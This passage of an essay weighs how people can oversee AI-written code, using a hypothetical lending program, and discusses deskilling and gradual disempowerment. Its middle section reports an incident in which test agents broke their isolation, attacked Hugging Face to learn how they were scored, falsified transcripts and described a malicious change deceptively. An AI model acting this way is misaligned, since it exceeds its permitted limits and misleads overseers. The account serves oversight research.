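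How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Four participants only asked it for code and pasted in the answers. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the AI write the code, but then asked it questions to understand it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the comparison suggests that people can learn from code they didn't write if they study it.

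The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, where experts get worse because they stop practising, from never-skilling, where novices never become good. The trial is evidence of never-skilling. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, but they were all new to Trio, and they took the quiz straight after the tasks. The trial doesn't show whether developers who have reviewed code for a decade would lose that ability if they stopped.

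*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 700-student programming course whose instructor graded written explanations and videos instead of code. More students failed the in-person tests, and she thought they had deluded themselves into believing they were learning. When she finally looked at the code, she immediately saw that it was poor and didn't meet the specification. She doubted that her teaching assistants could have seen this without a lot of training. This is one teacher's account rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a convincing explanation can accompany bad code and that it takes experience to notice.

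Even skilled people tend to check a system less carefully if it is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without checking them. They made these errors around 55% of the time when the information in front of them was enough to find the mistake. Code reviewers have more time to think than pilots, so their error rate may be quite different. But they may rarely see what they are looking for. If one change in 1,000 adds an unapproved rule and a reviewer reads 50 changes a week, she will see one about every five months.

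*The oversight paradox* argues that more capable AI can weaken oversight, because people keep their judgement by doing the work that the AI now does. A law can require that somebody be able to intervene, as the EU's AI Act does for credit assessment, but it can't ensure that this person knows when to intervene. The article suggests regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. Catalini and colleagues suggest that people could also rebuild their experience through simulated tasks. Both remedies cost money, and a company whose software seems to work perfectly may not want to pay for them.

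However, people don't need to preserve every skill that a machine replaces. For example, programmers who never read compiler output can still oversee their programs through the source code. If people can oversee AI-written code by some other means than reading it, losing the ability to read it may not matter much either.

### What could replace reading

Behavioural tests check what software does in situations that someone has chosen. The lender could take 1,000 past applications with 60 details each, and change one detail at a time to see whether the decision changes. This takes 60,000 runs. Changing every combination of three details takes about 34 million runs, which a computer could finish overnight if each took a thousandth of a second. Interpreting the results is harder, because income and debts are supposed to affect the decision. Many of the changes would alter it for good reasons,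 and someone would have to find those that altered it for reasons nobody had approved. The lender also has to trust whoever chose the tests, and trust that the software behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

A specification that people write and control could make unapproved reasons easier to spot. For example, the lender could list twelve facts that may affect a decision, prevent the agents from editing the list, and automatically reject any version of the software that uses other facts. This check would reject the rule about moving house. The managers would have to trust the people who wrote the list and the tool that enforces it. But if "years at current address" is on the list, an agent could use it to refuse many of the same people. The lender could add more detail to prevent this, but a specification that covered every such case might be as hard to understand as the program.

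Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to establish that a program has a particular property for every possible input. The lender could require a proof that two applicants who differ only in how often they have moved always get the same decision. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the program or the proof, because a separate checker would confirm it, but they would still have to trust the checker and whoever stated the property. Somebody also has to think of house moves before asking for a proof about them, just as somebody has to check that a theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted. Even with the proof, the program could still use "years at current address". AI systems can now write very long proofs, so verification may become much easier, but the lender will still have to work out which properties matter.

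AI reviewers can look for problems that no one has specified. The lender could ask a second model to read the entire program and list every reason it might refuse someone. This is the closest substitute for a human reader, and may well be better for a large program. But the lender has to trust the second model's honesty and judgement. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI agent and an AI checker can share blind spots, so their agreement may create false confidence. The reviewer might treat the rule about moving house as ordinary caution and leave it off the list. Using a model from another company would probably help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

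Finally, an AI could translate the program into a readable form on request. A translation alone doesn't check the program, and people have to trust the model that produces it. For example, a statement that the software "considers how stable an applicant's circumstances are" might be true and still leave out the rule it applies.

The lender could test a translation by having a reader use it to predict the decisions on 100 random applications. The rule affects 3% of applicants, so the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the reader would probably get only about three predictions wrong, and might dismiss them as noise. If she looked into those cases, she would have a good chance of finding the rule. This still requires someone willing and able to investigate, though she would have far less to read than the whole program.

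### What records are worth after an incident

Investigators had to rely on AI reviewers and AI summaries after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

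OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. They also found that the agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. Someone who saw only the break-in would have found it hard to work out either.

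The transcripts record how the agents worked and aren't finished products, so the incident is weak evidence about the value of readable code and better evidence about how people cope when there is too much to read. If each transcript had a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them. Many transcripts were several times longer than a million tokens.

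Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the analysis. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and the model wrote well over a thousand pages. One of the AI analysts left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change with an innocent-looking description, and the AI summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model as the analysts. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the analysts lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

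The investigators still thought AI help let them understand the incident much faster. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. This suggests that AI reviewers are most useful when a person can check the important passages. Checking was often hard here because a message made little sense without a lot of the surrounding text.

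The records weren't completely reliable either. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small experiments, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions. They seemed to leave the record of their reasoning unaltered, which probably made it more useful to the investigators. That record might become less trustworthy if agents came to expect it to affect their scores too.

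Better records also might not have prevented the attack. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents found a general way to produce the test's answers, but the investigation didn't start until more than two weeks after the attack ended. To stop its agents in time, a company needs to monitor them while they work, and at this speed the monitor would probably have to be another AI system.

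The incident did make some people want better access to records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested legally requiring AI companies to accept investigations like those that follow transport accidents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot".

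None of this is evidence that buyers will pay more for readable products. The people who spoke up wanted access and explanations from AI companies, not software to buy. OpenAI did make some of the effort by inviting the investigators back twice and giving them more data, but it also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had been aware they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It is too early to know whether companies will keep spending on better records once public attention fades.

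### Institutions that no longer need people

People might lose influence even if no AI system attacked anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work and thought. A government that depends on wage taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If it gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits, it has less reason to care whether citizens are well represented.

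According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI, because those that resisted would lose out. The changes would also reinforce each other. Companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. The paper describes this as a substantial risk and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

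Reading AI output is a small part of this argument. A lender that pays people to read its code has higher costs than one that doesn't, so it may lose customers unless it stops. After a few years, it might have no one who could find the rule about moving house. Sahoo describes a similar spiral in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). Institutions see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, which leaves them less able to use it the next time. People keep their votes and formal authority but eventually can't challenge what AI systems decide.

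This loss could begin while people are still doing much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Those teams could win if they were more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that any of this would leave all humans powerless. He argues that people would still own the companies and the AI systems even if nobody earned a wage. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument for disempowerment rely on either AI systems that don't really pursue human interests or a small group of people gaining power over everyone else. He guesses that a catastrophe from one of these problems is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power without either. He also expects people to notice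 a gradual problem as it develops and to respond with the help of truthful AI advisers.

Rob Wiblin raised a similar point about ownership in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud argues that competition could create a race to the bottom even if everyone had an AI perfectly loyal to them. Other defenders of the argument doubt that formal ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority, for instance, collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics reply that kings noticed they were losing power, since they lost much of it through rebellions and the threat of more.

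There are also political and practical objections. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Sahoo would reply that these powers are little use to people who can't understand what they are regulating. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A serious incident could interrupt that progress by leading governments to restrict AI.

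Davidson's truthful advisers matter most in this dispute for readable output. If managers and voters could ask an AI what the lending software does and get a complete and honest answer, they would lose little by not reading the code. But they would need a way to check that the answer was honest, as they would with translation on demand. Even a few people who could read the code would make false answers easier to catch.

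### The case for reading less

People can oversee an AI system without reading everything it produces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence as a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping these powers. The lender's managers could remain in charge without reading any code, just as they do without checking every invoice.

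Davidson argues that withholding control from AI systems that are well aligned with human interests could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. He compares leaving important decisions to people in such a world to leaving them to a ten-year-old. This argument depends heavily on knowing that the systems are well aligned. But he points out a risk that defenders of human review sometimes ignore, which is that a human reviewer can also make a good decision worse.

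Reading also has a mixed record as a safeguard, since bugs got past even Anthropic's careful reviewers. A tired engineer who approves 50 harmless changes a week may make managers feel safer without protecting anyone. If the software is reliable enough that she can skip most changes, she can spend more time on the few that affect people.

Suppose the lender's agents make 2,000 changes a year, and ten of them add a new reason to refuse applicants. An engineer who reads 100 changes at random has only a 40% chance of reading any of those ten. The lender could instead run last year's applications through the software after each change, and ask her to read only the changes that alter a decision. If there were 100 of these, she could read them all, including the ten that add a reason for refusal, in about the same time.

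This method would miss a rule that affects only applicants unlike last year's, and it would work badly if almost every change altered a few decisions. It still requires an engineer who can understand the 100 changes, and code clear enough for her to follow. The lender would therefore have a reason to pay for readability in about 5% of the changes, even if its software never needed repair, but only if its managers want to know why the software refuses people. If they care only about profit, someone outside the company, such as a regulator, would have to make them look.
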